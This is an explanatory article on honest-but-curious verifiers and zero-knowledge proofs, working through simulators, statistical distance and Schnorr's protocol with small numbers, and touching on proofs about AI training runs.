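# Honest-but-Curious Verifiers and What Checking a Computation Lets Them Learn

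## What does it mean to call a verifier honest but curious?

In cryptography, an honest-but-curious verifier, also called semi-honest or passive, follows the procedure for checking someone else's claim about a computation exactly, then studies everything it received for whatever else it can learn. The claim can be as small as "this number has two prime factors" or as large as "this company trained this model on this data". The term describes one of the standard assumptions that the designer of a check can make about how badly the verifier might behave. The assumption matters whenever the party making the claim has secrets, because the most obvious way to prove a claim is often to hand over the secret that makes it true.

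### Provers, verifiers and the number 91

Much of the vocabulary goes back to the 1980s. In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) described an exchange in which a prover tries to convince a verifier that a statement is true. They put no limit on the prover's computing power, but the verifier must finish in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the statement's length. Both parties may toss coins, and the verifier may ask questions before accepting or rejecting. The transcript is the full record of the messages they exchange.

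A prover can convince a verifier of the statement "91 is the product of two primes" by sending 7 and 13. The verifier multiplies them, gets 91, checks that both are prime, and accepts. The pair (7, 13) is the prover's witness, the secret that makes the statement true. In *Efficient Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems*, Bootle, Cerulli and colleagues write this as a relation *R* between a statement *u* and a witness *w*, where anyone can quickly check whether *R* holds. In this example, *R* holds when *w* is a pair of primes whose product is *u*.

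A proof system must be complete and sound. Completeness means that an honest prover with a true statement convinces the verifier. Soundness means that no prover, even by cheating, convinces the verifier of a false one. Goldwasser and colleagues allow a tiny error in both. For every power *k* and any long enough statement of length *n*, the verifier must accept a true statement with probability at least 1 − *n*<sup>−*k*</sup> and a false one with probability at most *n*<sup>−*k*</sup>. Repeating the exchange and taking a majority vote shrinks the error further. The proof about 91 has no error, because the verifier always accepts 7 and 13, and no pair of primes multiplies to 90, which is 2 × 3 × 3 × 5.

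This proof is completely convincing, but it also reveals the whole secret. With 91 this hardly matters, since anyone can find the factors in a few seconds. But the widely used RSA encryption scheme relies on numbers hundreds of digits long whose prime factors only the key's owner knows, and the same kind of proof about one of those would reveal the key. The problem isn't limited to factoring. The simplest way to show that a network contains a round trip visiting every point exactly once is to exhibit the trip, and Goldwasser and colleagues use that case to illustrate that a proof usually conveys more than the bare fact. They also mention an earlier protocol by Goldwasser and Micali that convinces a verifier that a number has exactly two distinct prime divisors without revealing them. So a different way of proving the same statement can avoid the leak.

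Completeness and soundness concern only the verifier's verdict, not what else it learns. Bootle and colleagues give the example of an election in which voters encrypt a 0 or a 1, and the election authority adds up the encrypted votes without opening any single ballot. A dishonest voter could encrypt a 2 and vote twice, so each voter proves to the authority, acting as verifier, that the ballot is valid. Completeness means the authority accepts honest ballots, and soundness means it rejects a 2. A separate property, zero knowledge, is needed to keep the vote itself hidden from the authority.

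Claims about training usually need a stronger form of soundness. *ZKBoost* (2026), a system for proving that a certain kind of decision-tree model came from a given dataset, requires that a prover who passes the check possess a valid witness. Proving only that a witness exists would establish little, because a dataset that would produce a given model may well exist even if the company never held it.

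Nearly every scheme also uses a commitment, a value that the prover publishes early to fix some data so that the prover cannot swap it later. *Secure Multi-Party Computation*, a manuscript by the cryptographer Oded Goldreich, defines it for a single bit with two conditions: no commitment to 0 is also a possible commitment to 1, and no feasible procedure can tell a commitment to 0 from a commitment to 1. The first condition binds the prover and the second hides the data. A commitment can bind the prover without hiding the data. If the prover commits to the factor 7 by publishing its hash (a short fingerprint that a fixed public function computes), the prover cannot in practice switch to another number, but a verifier can hash every number below 91 and see which one matches. A hiding commitment mixes in a random value to prevent this.

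### How badly might the verifier behave?

Goldreich's manuscript defines a semi-honest party as one that follows the protocol properly but keeps a record of its intermediate computations. It only needs to keep its coin tosses and the messages it received, since it can recompute the rest. The party's view, written (*y*, *r*, *m*<sub>1</sub>, …, *m*<sub>*t*</sub>), consists of its input *y*, its coin tosses *r* and the *t* messages it received. The manuscript identifies the semi-honest party with the "honest verifier" in definitions of zero knowledge.

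"Honest" therefore describes only the verifier's conduct during the exchange. It draws its random questions as the protocol instructs and asks nothing extra. "Curious" means it may analyze its view in any way that takes a feasible amount of computing time. It may also combine the view with what it knows from elsewhere, which *Introduction to Secure Computation* (Katz and Thiruvengadam, 2013) includes in the definition as an additional input. In the threat model of *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a scheme for proving facts about a language model, the auditor follows the procedure and reports accept or reject correctly, but may try to use the transcript to recover the model's weights, its activations (the intermediate values a network computes) or the private training text.

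At the mild end of the scale, the prover trusts the verifier completely and has no reason to hide anything from it. The trusted verifier in *Training Witnesses* (2026) comes close to this, since it has access to the full initial state of the training run. The classical definitions of secure joint computation treat honest participants similarly. *MPC with Friends and Foes*, by Alon, Omri and Paskin-Cherniavsky, points out that these definitions don't count it as a breach when an honest party happens to learn private information. An honest-but-curious verifier is trusted one step less. At the far end, a malicious verifier may depart from the protocol in any way, for instance by sending a carefully constructed question where the rules call for a random one.

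In 2007, Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* introduced an adversary between honest-but-curious and malicious, one that is willing to cheat but not if it is likely to be caught. This covert adversary was meant to model business, political and diplomatic settings, where getting caught damages a reputation. Honest parties must detect any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε, a number between 0 and 1 called the deterrence factor. In the basic protocol, one party sends two scrambled copies of the computation and the other opens one at random to inspect it, which gives ε = 1/2; ten copies give 9/10. The weakest version of the guarantee needs only about twice the computation and bandwidth of the underlying semi-honest protocol.

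Covert security is more efficient but gives only a fair chance of catching a cheat, and one who escapes detection may get everything. With ε = 1/2, someone who cheats in five separate runs escapes detection every time with probability at most 1/32. Repetition therefore strengthens the deterrent, but the cheat may already have learned the secret in the first run. The protocol itself must also detect the cheating. Aumann and Lindell considered a looser definition, under which an adversary counts as covert if its messages look like honest ones. They rejected it partly because an adversary willing to accept a one-in-a-million risk of being caught would fall outside the definition and could then learn everyone's inputs every time.

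### A term from joint computation

The idea of a semi-honest party originated in secure multiparty computation rather than in work on verifiers. In secure multiparty computation, several people compute something from their private inputs, such as the average of their salaries, without showing the inputs to one another. In 1987 Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson showed how to do this for any function. Goldreich (2003), in *How to Play any Mental Game*, requires either that a majority of participants be honest or that all of them be semi-honest, meaning that they send the messages the protocol prescribes but keep track of intermediate results. Every participant has inputs and receives messages, so any of them can be curious.

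In his manuscript, Goldreich uses the semi-honest assumption partly as an intermediate step. He first builds protocols for semi-honest parties, then gives a general method for forcing arbitrary parties to behave that way. He also argues that the model is realistic in some settings, because altering a complicated program may be harder than recording what passes through it. Aumann and Lindell think it suits only parties that essentially trust each other. Which view fits an actual auditor depends on what the auditor stands to gain and lose.

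Checking a claim is the lopsided special case of joint computation. A footnote in *Secure Multi-Party Computation* writes it as the function

*f*(*x*, *y*) = (λ, (*x*, χ<sub>*L*</sub>(*x*))).

Here *x* is the statement, *y* is the verifier's input, which does not affect the function's output, and *L* is the set of true statements. The prover receives nothing (the empty string λ). The verifier receives the statement and a bit, χ<sub>*L*</sub>(*x*), which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise.

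Designers often make different assumptions about the prover and the verifier because their roles differ so much. *zkLLMPoT* assumes a malicious trainer and a semi-honest auditor. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) reports the same assumptions for Confidential-DPproof, which lets a company prove to an auditor that its training followed a recipe for limiting what a model reveals about individual records. This makes some sense because the company has an obvious motive to lie about its training, while the auditor's motive to cheat is less obvious. But designers can choose differently, and *ZKBoost* states its privacy requirement for a malicious verifier. Two systems can therefore both advertise zero knowledge but promise it against different kinds of verifier.

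### What the claim says, what the verdict adds, what the messages leak

The function above also helps sort what a verifier learns into the statement, the answer, and anything else that reaches the verifier.

Some of what the verifier learns comes from the claim. *Overview of Verifiable Computing Techniques Providing Private and Public Verification* (Buchmann, Demirel and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a database query for the average income of a firm's employees, which should not leak individual incomes to the verifier. Suppose the firm has two employees, and one of them is the verifier, who earns $40,000. If the claim is that the average is $50,000, the verifier can work out that the other employee earns $60,000. Cryptography cannot prevent this, because the other salary follows from the claim and the verifier's own salary, so preventing it requires making a different claim or none.

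The verdict adds at most one bit, and a verifier who already believed the claim learns almost nothing from it. Rejection is weaker evidence than acceptance. Under the definition that Goldwasser and colleagues use, a prover never has to demonstrate that a false statement is false, so a rejection shows only that this attempt at a proof failed. Over repeated proofs, however, single bits add up. If a verifier may name any threshold and receive a proof either that a salary is above it or that it is not, the verifier can halve the range each time and determine any whole-dollar salary below $131,072 (2<sup>17</sup>) in 17 rounds, even if every proof is flawless.

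Anything the verifier learns beyond the claim and the verdict comes from the messages, and only this leakage is due to the protocol's design. In the proof about 91, the verifier learns from the claim and the verdict that the number has two prime factors, and it learns the factors themselves from the message. An ideal protocol would leave the verifier with only the claim and the verdict. The formal definition makes this precise by requiring that the verifier could have produced a convincing imitation of its view without the prover.

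Separating what the claim reveals from what the proof reveals shows who is responsible for a leak. In *zkLLMPoT*, the claim is that a committed model has a particular loss, a measure of prediction error, on text the auditor chose. The proof should reveal only that the stated loss is correct, but the auditor learns the loss itself however good the proof is. If the loss turns out to be sensitive, the fault lies with whoever agreed to let the auditor ask for it.

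### When the prover has something to hide

In some settings, the verifier's curiosity is not a concern. *Non-Interactive Verifiable Computing* (Gennaro, Gentry and Parno, 2009) considers a client with a weak computer that sends its data to stronger machines and wants to check the answers with little work. After one preparation step, which takes time proportional to the size of the program, each check takes time proportional to the length of the answer. The client is the verifier and the data are its own, so a proof about them reveals nothing it doesn't already have. The client instead needs protection from the machine doing the work, and the scheme hides both inputs and outputs from that machine.

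Researchers use the term "output privacy" in nearly opposite senses. Buchmann and colleagues use it to mean that the verifier must not learn the inputs behind a result, and they use "input privacy" to mean that the server must not learn the data. Gennaro and colleagues use "output privacy" to mean that the server must not learn the result.

The verifier's curiosity matters when the secrets belong to the prover or to someone the prover is responsible for. *Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Computing* (Bontekoe, Karastoyanova and Turkmen, 2023), a survey of 37 schemes that combine privacy with checkable results, gives elections and auctions as examples, where the public should be able to confirm the outcome without seeing the ballots or bids. Similarly, in AI training, the developer wants to convince others of claims about its weights, training data and methods without revealing them.

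Some proposals for checking training come close to repeating the mistake with 7 and 13. *PoLO* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual proof of learning, a record of training offered as evidence that it took place. The record contains the model's weights at successive stages, the batches of data used in each step and the settings, most of which a developer would want to keep private. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an early proposal for enforcing rules on large training runs, was designed to avoid this. Its verifier holds hashes of the weight snapshots and training data, while a computing cluster runs the checks on the weights and data themselves.

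The verifier in such schemes may be a client who paid for the training, an outside auditor, a buyer on a model marketplace or a regulator. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) extends the role to a government body or third party that checks whether another state is keeping to an agreement. The secrets may also belong to someone other than the prover. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), a regulator wants evidence that a company applied its advertised privacy protections during training. The training records come from the company's users, so showing the regulator everything would expose their data.

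## How can one prove that an honest verifier learns nothing?

In an ideal protocol, the verifier learns only the verdict on the claim. Goldwasser and colleagues found a way to prove that a protocol meets this ideal without listing everything a clever verifier might extract from the messages. They asked whether the verifier, knowing only that the claim is true, could have produced by itself everything it saw, without the prover. If so, the verifier can work out nothing after the exchange that it couldn't have worked out without it.

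*The Complexity of Zero Knowledge* (Vadhan, 2007) gives a simple example of an honest verifier learning nothing. Two networks of points and links are isomorphic if relabeling the points of one turns it into the other. A prover wants to convince a verifier that two networks are not isomorphic. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one, shuffles its labels at random and sends the result, and the prover replies with which network it came from. If the networks are isomorphic, the shuffled copies look alike and the prover has to guess. If they are not, a prover with enough computing power always answers correctly, so its only message is the result of the verifier's own coin toss. Anyone could produce a record of this exchange by tossing a coin, shuffling the chosen network and filling in the prover's answer.

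### The simulator and the view

A simulator is a procedure that produces such an imitation. It receives the statement but not the witness, and it must finish in polynomial time. Without the time limit, a simulator could factor any number, so a prover who sent the factors would count as revealing nothing.

The simulator has to imitate the verifier's whole view, including its coin tosses. Goldwasser and colleagues show why with a protocol in which the verifier picks a random number, squares it and sends the remainder after division by some *n* whose factors the prover knows. The prover replies with a random square root of that remainder. If *n* is 91 again and the verifier picks 10, it sends 9, the remainder of 100. Four numbers below 91 have squares that leave a remainder of 9, namely 3, 10, 81 and 88, and the prover returns one of them at random, say 3. The two messages, 9 and 3, are easy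 to fake, because a simulator can choose 3 first and then square it. But the verifier also remembers that it started from 10, so it can compute 10 − 3 = 7 and 10 + 3 = 13, the factors of 91, while following the protocol exactly. A reply of 88 would also have let it find the factors, but 10 or 81 would not, so each run gives away the factors with probability 1/2. A definition that required the simulator to imitate only the messages would wrongly accept this protocol.

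The formal definition uses the notation of the previous section, with a statement *u*, a witness *w* and a relation *R* between them. A proof system is honest-verifier zero-knowledge if there is a polynomial-time procedure *S* such that, for every pair (*u*, *w*) that satisfies *R*, the two distributions

View<sub>*V*</sub>(*u*, *w*)  and  *S*(*u*)

are indistinguishable. The left side is what the prescribed verifier *V* sees when it follows the protocol with a prover who holds *w*. The right side is the simulator's output, and *w* does not appear in it. Both sides are random, so it proves nothing that one imitation happens to match one real view. What has to match is how often each possible view occurs. Katz, Koo and colleagues (2004), in *Lecture 17*, point out that the definition models an honest-but-curious verifier and also an outsider who eavesdrops on an honest exchange.

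### Perfect, statistical and computational

Indistinguishability can have three strengths. Goldwasser and colleagues explain them with a judge who receives samples, either all from real exchanges or all from the simulator, and must decide where they came from.

In perfect zero knowledge, the two distributions are identical, so the judge cannot tell them apart with any number of samples or any amount of computing. The protocol for networks has this property against an honest verifier.

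In statistical zero knowledge the distributions may differ, but only by a negligible amount. The measure is the statistical distance

Δ = ½ Σ<sub>*v*</sub> | Pr[View = *v*] − Pr[*S* = *v*] |,

where the sum runs over all possible views *v*. It equals the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any single event. Goldreich, Sahai and Vadhan, in *Honest-Verifier Statistical Zero-Knowledge Equals General Statistical Zero-Knowledge*, require that Δ eventually fall below 1/*p*(|*u*|) for every positive polynomial *p*, where |*u*| is the length of the statement. The judge may compute forever but sees only a polynomial number of samples.

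An exercise in Schoenmakers's *Lecture Notes Cryptographic Protocols* (2026) shows how such a small difference arises. The prover hides a secret digit from 0 to 9 by adding a random number from 0 to 9,999 and sending the sum, while the simulator sends a random number from 0 to 9,999. Each sum from 9 to 9,999 has the same probability whatever the digit is, but the smallest and largest sums reveal something about it. For example, a sum of 10,008 is possible only if the digit is 9. The statistical distance is at most 9/10,000, and each extra digit in the random number makes this bound ten times smaller.

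In computational zero knowledge, the distributions may be completely different, as long as no polynomial-time judge can tell them apart except with negligible advantage. Vadhan's example is a proof that someone can color a map with three colors so that no two neighbors match. The prover randomly swaps the three colors, locks each region's color in a box and hands over the boxes. The verifier names one border, and the prover unlocks the boxes for the two regions that share it. An honest verifier sees two random, different colors, which it could have picked itself. If no valid coloring exists, at least one border must fail the check, so on a map with 100 borders a cheating prover passes 1,000 rounds of this with probability at most 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 0.00004.

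In a real protocol, hiding commitments replace the boxes. The simulator chooses the border first, then commits to two different random colors for the regions on either side and to red for every other region. A judge with unlimited computing power could break the commitments and see that the coloring is invalid, but a judge limited to feasible computation cannot.

This weakest form is also the most widely applicable. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, showed that, if secure encryption exists, every claim with a quickly checkable witness has a proof of this kind. Statistical zero knowledge probably cannot cover all of these claims. Block (2026), in *Lecture 12*, explains that otherwise two classes of problems called AM and coAM would coincide, which complexity theorists do not believe. Vadhan describes how to avoid this limit by accepting soundness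 only against provers with limited computing power. For claims in general, then, the designer has to choose whether the prover's secrecy or the verifier's confidence will depend on some problem staying hard. A verifier can store a transcript for decades, so secrecy that is only computational may fail if someone later solves the problem.

Block counts roughly 24 notions of zero-knowledge proof, which combine one of three strengths, an honest or dishonest verifier, the presence or absence of prior information, and one of two kinds of soundness. He thinks people who say "zero-knowledge proof" without qualification usually promise at least the computational, honest-verifier kind.

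### Schnorr's protocol in small numbers

Schnorr (1990), in *Efficient Identification and Signatures for Smart Cards*, designed a protocol with which a card can prove that it holds a secret key. In the usual modern notation, the prover knows a number *x* such that *y* = *g*<sup>*x*</sup>, where *g* and *y* are public and all arithmetic is modulo a prime, meaning that one keeps only the remainder after dividing by it. Here the prime is 23 and *g* = 2. The powers of 2 modulo 23 are

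2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12, 1,

and then the list repeats, so 2 has order 11 and exponents matter only modulo 11. The prover's secret is *x* = 3 and its public key is *y* = 2³ = 8.

Every number on the list is a power of 2, so 8 must have an exponent, and the prover has to show that it knows that exponent. With a list this short, anyone can find it, but Schnorr proposed a prime of at least 512 bits and an order of at least 140 bits, which made the search impractical.

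One run has three messages and a check:

1. The prover picks a random *r* from 0 to 10, here 5, and sends *a* = 2<sup>5</sup> = 32, which is 9 modulo 23.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge *c* from 0 to 10, here 4.
3. The prover answers with *z* = *r* + *cx* = 5 + 4 × 3 = 17, which is 6 modulo 11.
4. The verifier checks that *g*<sup>*z*</sup> = *a* · *y*<sup>*c*</sup>. On the left, 2<sup>6</sup> = 64, which is 18 modulo 23. On the right, 8<sup>4</sup> is 2 modulo 23, and 9 × 2 = 18.

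An honest prover always passes, because *g*<sup>*r* + *cx*</sup> = *g*<sup>*r*</sup> · (*g*<sup>*x*</sup>)<sup>*c*</sup>. The verifier now has a 6 that the prover computed directly from its secret, and it is not obvious that this 6 reveals nothing about the secret.

### Writing the transcript without the secret

The simulator knows *y* = 8 but not *x*. It can still produce a transcript that passes the check, because it fills in the messages in a different order. It picks *c* and *z* first and then computes *a* = *g*<sup>*z*</sup> / *y*<sup>*c*</sup>.

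| Real run (uses *x* = 3) | Simulator (uses only *y* = 8) |
|---|---|
| picks *r* = 5 | picks *c* = 4 |
| computes *a* = 2<sup>5</sup> = 9 | picks *z* = 6 |
| receives *c* = 4 | computes *a* = 2<sup>6</sup> / 8<sup>4</sup> = 18 / 2 = 9 |
| computes *z* = 5 + 4 × 3 = 6 | |
| transcript (9, 4, 6) | transcript (9, 4, 6) |

The simulation also works for other choices. With *c* = 7 and *z* = 1, the simulator computes *a* = 2 / 12, which is 4 modulo 23 because 4 × 12 = 48 leaves a remainder of 2. A real prover who picked *r* = 2, a value the simulator doesn't need, would also have sent 4 and, after a challenge of 7, answered 1, since 2 + 7 × 3 = 23 is 1 modulo 11.

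We still need to show that both procedures produce every passing transcript equally often. In a real run with *c* = 4, the product *cx* is 12, or 1 modulo 11, so the answer *z* is always one more than *r*, modulo 11. Since *r* is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 10, so is *z*. Any other challenge also shifts *r* by a fixed amount, so *z* is uniformly random whatever the challenge and the secret. This is like hiding a digit by adding a random number, except that the sum wraps around at 11, so there are no extreme values that could reveal something about the secret. Once *c* and *z* are known, only one *a* passes the check. A real run therefore produces a uniformly random pair (*c*, *z*) and the matching *a*, which is exactly what the simulator outputs. Each of the 121 passing transcripts has probability 1/121 in both cases. In a group of order *n*, as Schoenmakers shows, the probability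 is 1/*n*².

The honest verifier tosses coins only to choose *c*, which is already in the transcript, so the transcript is its whole view. Schnorr's protocol is therefore perfect honest-verifier zero-knowledge. The guarantee also holds over many runs, since the simulator can produce a transcript for each one. The argument requires *c* to be random. Schnorr wrote that his scheme is not zero-knowledge in general, because a verifier may choose *c* after looking at *a*.

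### Why a cheating prover cannot use the simulator

The proof can still be convincing even though anyone can write a passing transcript without the secret. The simulator writes both sides of the conversation, so it can choose the challenge before it computes *a*, but a prover facing a live verifier has to send *a* first.

A cheat can still gamble. It can guess that the challenge will be 4, choose *z* = 6, send *a* = 9 and pass if the guess is right. Suppose that the verifier sends 7 instead. The cheat now needs a *z* with 2<sup>*z*</sup> = 9 × 8<sup>7</sup>, which is 16 modulo 23, and finding it is as hard as finding *x*. The right answer is 4, and a prover that could give both answers would have two equations modulo 11:

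6 = *r* + 4*x*  and  4 = *r* + 7*x*.

Subtracting them gives 3*x* = −2, which is 9 modulo 11, so *x* = 3. Anyone who can answer two different challenges after the same *a* can therefore compute the secret. Without the secret, a prover can prepare for only one challenge in 11, or one in 2<sup>72</sup> with the challenge length that Schnorr suggested.

Villar (2025) remarks in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs Notes* that the real and simulated procedures differ mainly in the order in which they generate the parts. The order convinces the verifier during the live exchange, but the record doesn't show it. An auditor who took part knows that *a* came before *c*, but showing (9, 4, 6) to a colleague afterwards proves nothing, because the auditor could have made it up. Order also explains why a proof usually needs some interaction. If the whole proof were one message, with no prior setup, a cheat could send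 the simulator's output. Katz and colleagues conclude that such proofs are possible only for claims that the verifier could have checked unaided.

Some protocols let the prover use the simulator for part of the proof. Suppose that the prover knows the exponent for the key 8 but not for another key, 13, and wants to show that it knows one of the two without revealing which. In the method Schoenmakers describes, the prover simulates a run for 13 in advance, with challenge 10, answer 3 and therefore *a* = 12. It then starts a real run for 8 with *a* = 9 and sends both values of *a*. The verifier replies with a single challenge, say 4, which the prover may split into two parts that add up to 4 modulo 11. One part must be 10, because the simulated run already uses it, so the other is 5, and the honest answer to it is 5 + 5 × 3 = 20, or 9 modulo 11. Both runs pass, and because real and simulated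 runs have the same distribution, the verifier cannot tell which one the prover simulated. A prover who knew neither exponent would have to fix both parts in advance and hope that they added up to the challenge. The claim that an encrypted ballot contains a 0 or a 1 has the same either-or form.

### What the definition leaves out

Zero knowledge does not protect information that can be worked out from the claim itself, such as the other employee's pay in the average-salary example. Schnorr's protocol with the small numbers above is perfectly zero-knowledge, but anyone can find *x* = 3 by reading down the list of 11 powers. The definition describes what happens as statements grow longer, so it does not determine how large a particular key must be to be safe. A designer has to choose the key size separately, by estimating how hard it is to recover the witness from the claim.

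A message that reveals nothing to one verifier can reveal a secret to another who already holds extra information. Suppose the prover sends its witness encrypted under a third party's public key. To a verifier without the private key, this looks like encrypted junk, which a simulator can produce. A verifier with the key can read the witness. To address this, Goldwasser and colleagues gave the verifier an extra string *H*, representing anything it knew or saw beforehand, and required that a simulator with the same *H* still produce a matching view. The simplest textbook definitions omit *H*. Including it let Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a zero-knowledge protocol stays zero-knowledge when repeated a polynomial number of times, which they could not prove without it.

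The view contains coin tosses and messages, but not how long each message took to arrive, how much power the prover's machine drew or anything else about the physical exchange. If a prover computes 2<sup>*r*</sup> with *r* successive multiplications by 2, a verifier with a good clock could work out from the delay that *r* = 5, then solve 6 = 5 + 4*x* modulo 11 to get *x* = 3. The proof that the transcripts are simulatable would still be correct, because transcripts do not include times.

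Finally, the simulation argument assumes that the prover draws a fresh, uniformly random *r* each time. If it uses *r* = 5 twice, an honest verifier sees *a* = 9 twice. If the two challenges differ, the verifier can then solve for *x* with the same pair of equations that exposed the cheating prover, so a repeated *r* reveals *x* through the same property that makes the proof convincing.

Less obvious patterns can be just as damaging. Schnorr wanted to save smart cards the work of computing *g*<sup>*r*</sup>, so he proposed that a card store eight ready-made pairs of *r* and *g*<sup>*r*</sup>, mix them to get the pair for each run, and replace one stored pair every time. After an attack broke the first version, he published a stronger one and conjectured that breaking it would take 2<sup>72</sup> steps. de Rooij (1997), in *On Schnorr's Preprocessing for Digital Signature Schemes*, recovered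 the secret key in about 2<sup>31</sup> steps from about 666 consecutive transcripts. Each mix depends on a random ordering of the eight stored numbers, and there are only 40,320 orderings. When two suitably spaced runs use the same ordering, the unknown values of *r* cancel and leave an equation in which the secret key is the only unknown. The attacker tries every ordering on every suitable pair of runs and tests each resulting key against the public key.

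De Rooij's attack also works on scattered groups of nine consecutive runs instead of one long unbroken series, though it then needs about 360,000 transcripts. In either case the attacker never has to send an unusual challenge, so an honest verifier could carry out the whole attack from its own records.

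## What can a verifier gain by breaking the rules?

A protocol that teaches an honest verifier nothing can still teach a dishonest one something. In the proof that two networks are not isomorphic, the verifier sends a shuffled copy of one of them, *H*, and the prover names the network it came from. An honest verifier made *H* itself, so it already knows the answer. But a dishonest verifier might have a third network that it knows matches one of the two, and be unable to work out which because the networks are too large. It can send that network as *H* and learn the answer from the prover. Goldreich and colleagues pointed out this weakness in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* and concluded that the protocol is probably not zero-knowledge in general.

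Other protocols have the same problem if they rely on the verifier asking only questions it already knows the answers to. Schoenmakers describes a simple login protocol in which the verifier encrypts a random message under the prover's public key, and the prover proves its identity by decrypting it. A dishonest verifier can instead send a message that someone else encrypted for the prover and get it back in plain text.

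*Private Proofs of When and Where* (2026) describes a way to prove that one is in a region without revealing the exact spot. The privacy guarantee holds only for honest verifiers, who send signals toward every point of the region. A dishonest verifier can aim at only some of the points and learn from the response whether the prover is there, which the paper calls a "poke-around-in-the-dark" attack. The paper argues that no protocol that needs aimed signals to every point can be zero-knowledge against malicious verifiers, and suggests restricting verifiers to broadcasting.

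### Making the verifier show that it knows the answer

Goldreich and colleagues repaired the network protocol by making the verifier first convince the prover that it knows how *H* arose, without revealing which network it used. If the networks have *n* points, each round now goes as follows:

1. The verifier makes *H* as before. It also makes *n*² test pairs, each containing a shuffled copy of both networks in random order, and sends everything to the prover.
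2. The prover tosses a coin for each pair and sends the results.
3. For each pair that came up heads, the verifier reveals how it shuffled both copies, which shows that it made the pair properly. For each pair that came up tails, it reveals a relabeling that turns *H* into one member of the pair.
4. If everything checks out, the prover names the network that *H* came from.

A verifier that doesn't know where *H* came from can prepare each pair for only one result of the coin toss. It can make a proper pair, which it cannot link to *H*, or put a shuffled copy of *H* into the pair, which it then cannot show to be proper. With 10 points there are 100 pairs, so it gets an answer with probability 2<sup>−100</sup>. The extra messages don't help a cheating prover either. If the two networks are isomorphic, what the verifier reveals fits both equally well, so the prover still has to guess.

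Full zero knowledge is a requirement about every possible verifier. For every polynomial-time strategy *V*\*, however dishonest, there must be an efficient simulator *S*<sub>*V*\*</sub> such that

View<sub>*V*\*</sub>(*u*, *w*)  and  *S*<sub>*V*\*</sub>(*u*)

are indistinguishable. The simulator may run the verifier's program, return it to an earlier state and run it again, which cryptographers call rewinding. In the repaired protocol, the simulator sends one set of coin tosses, collects the replies, rewinds the verifier and sends another set. Any pair that came up heads once and tails once gives it two facts: how the pair came from the two networks, and how *H* matches a member of the pair. Combining them shows which network *H* came from, so the simulator can give the right answer without the prover. A verifier might be able to reply to only one particular set of tosses. The simulator then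 has to try every relabeling, 3,628,800 of them for 10 points, but it gets into this position so rarely that its average running time hardly changes.

The same idea underlies the "compiler" of Goldreich and colleagues, the general method for forcing the parties in a secure multiparty computation to behave semi-honestly. With each message, a party proves in zero knowledge that it computed the message as instructed, so the others can check its conduct without learning its private inputs. This works less directly on a verifier whose only message is a random number, since any number could have come from honest coin tosses.

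### A bad challenge and a reset

In Schnorr's protocol the verifier's only message is the challenge *c*. Schoenmakers changes the protocol slightly to show how much can depend on that challenge. The prover answers with *z* = *cr* + *x* instead of *r* + *cx*, and the verifier checks that *g*<sup>*z*</sup> = *a*<sup>*c*</sup> · *y*. With the earlier numbers (*x* = 3, *r* = 5, *a* = 9) and challenge 4, the answer is 4 × 5 + 3 = 23, or 1 modulo 11. The check holds because 2<sup>1</sup> = 2 and 9<sup>4</sup> × 8 is also 2 modulo 23.

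The random term *cr* hides *x* completely unless the challenge is 0, in which case the answer is *x* itself. An honest verifier would draw 0 once in 11 runs on average here, but almost never with 256-bit numbers, so at realistic sizes the altered protocol is honest-verifier zero-knowledge. A dishonest verifier can choose 0 and learn the key in one run.

The original Schnorr protocol has no such fatal challenge, but it does fail if the verifier can reset the prover. Suppose that the prover runs on a virtual machine and the verifier can restore it from a snapshot taken just after it sent *a* = 9. The verifier sends *c* = 4 and receives *z* = 6. It then restores the snapshot, sends *c* = 7 and receives *z* = 4. Since both answers used the same *r*,

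*x* = (6 − 4) / (4 − 7) = 3 modulo 11.

This is the calculation that exposes a prover who accidentally repeats *r*, except that here the verifier causes the repetition.

Even full zero knowledge doesn't protect against resets, because its definition lets the verifier send anything but assumes the prover uses fresh random numbers in every run. Proofs of knowledge are especially exposed because their definition requires an efficient procedure, called an extractor, that obtains the witness from any successful prover it can rewind. A verifier that can reset the prover can therefore run the extractor itself and learn the witness.

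### Why nobody has proved Schnorr's protocol fully zero-knowledge

Schnorr also proposed a slower version, in which the challenge is only 0 or 1 and the parties repeat the exchange many times. Schoenmakers shows that this version is zero-knowledge against any verifier. The simulator guesses the challenge, computes an *a* that lets it answer that challenge, and sends *a* to the verifier's program. If it guessed 1 and picked *z* = 6, for example, it sends *a* = 2<sup>6</sup> / 8, which is 8 modulo 23. If the verifier's challenge matches the guess, the simulator keeps the exchange. Otherwise it rewinds the program and tries again. Because *a* has the same distribution for either guess, the guess is right half the time whatever strategy the verifier uses, and each exchange takes two attempts on average.

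A cheating prover can also guess right half the time. Reducing its chance of success to 2<sup>−72</sup>, the level that the one-round protocol reaches with the challenge length Schnorr suggested, takes 72 exchanges in sequence and about 72 times the computation.

When there are many possible challenges, the simulator almost always guesses wrong. If the verifier takes *a* modulo 11 as its challenge, a simulator that chose *c* = 4 and *z* = 6 computes *a* = 9, so the challenge is 9 and the guess of 4 is wrong. The simulator succeeds after about 11 attempts here, but with Schnorr's challenge length it would need about 2<sup>72</sup>. This simulator's failure doesn't prove that every other simulator would fail too.

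Rotem showed in *Goldreich-Krawczyk Revisited* (2025) that two broad kinds of simulator cannot work. The first is a black-box simulator, which may run and rewind the verifier's program but not examine its code. Such a simulator for Schnorr's protocol would give a fast way to recover *x* from *y*, the problem whose difficulty protects the key. The second works for every group of numbers without using the way a particular group writes its elements. Rotem rules it out with a verifier that takes its challenge from the first half of the digits of *a*. Any remaining simulator would have to use both the verifier's code and the details of the group, which Rotem considers unlikely.

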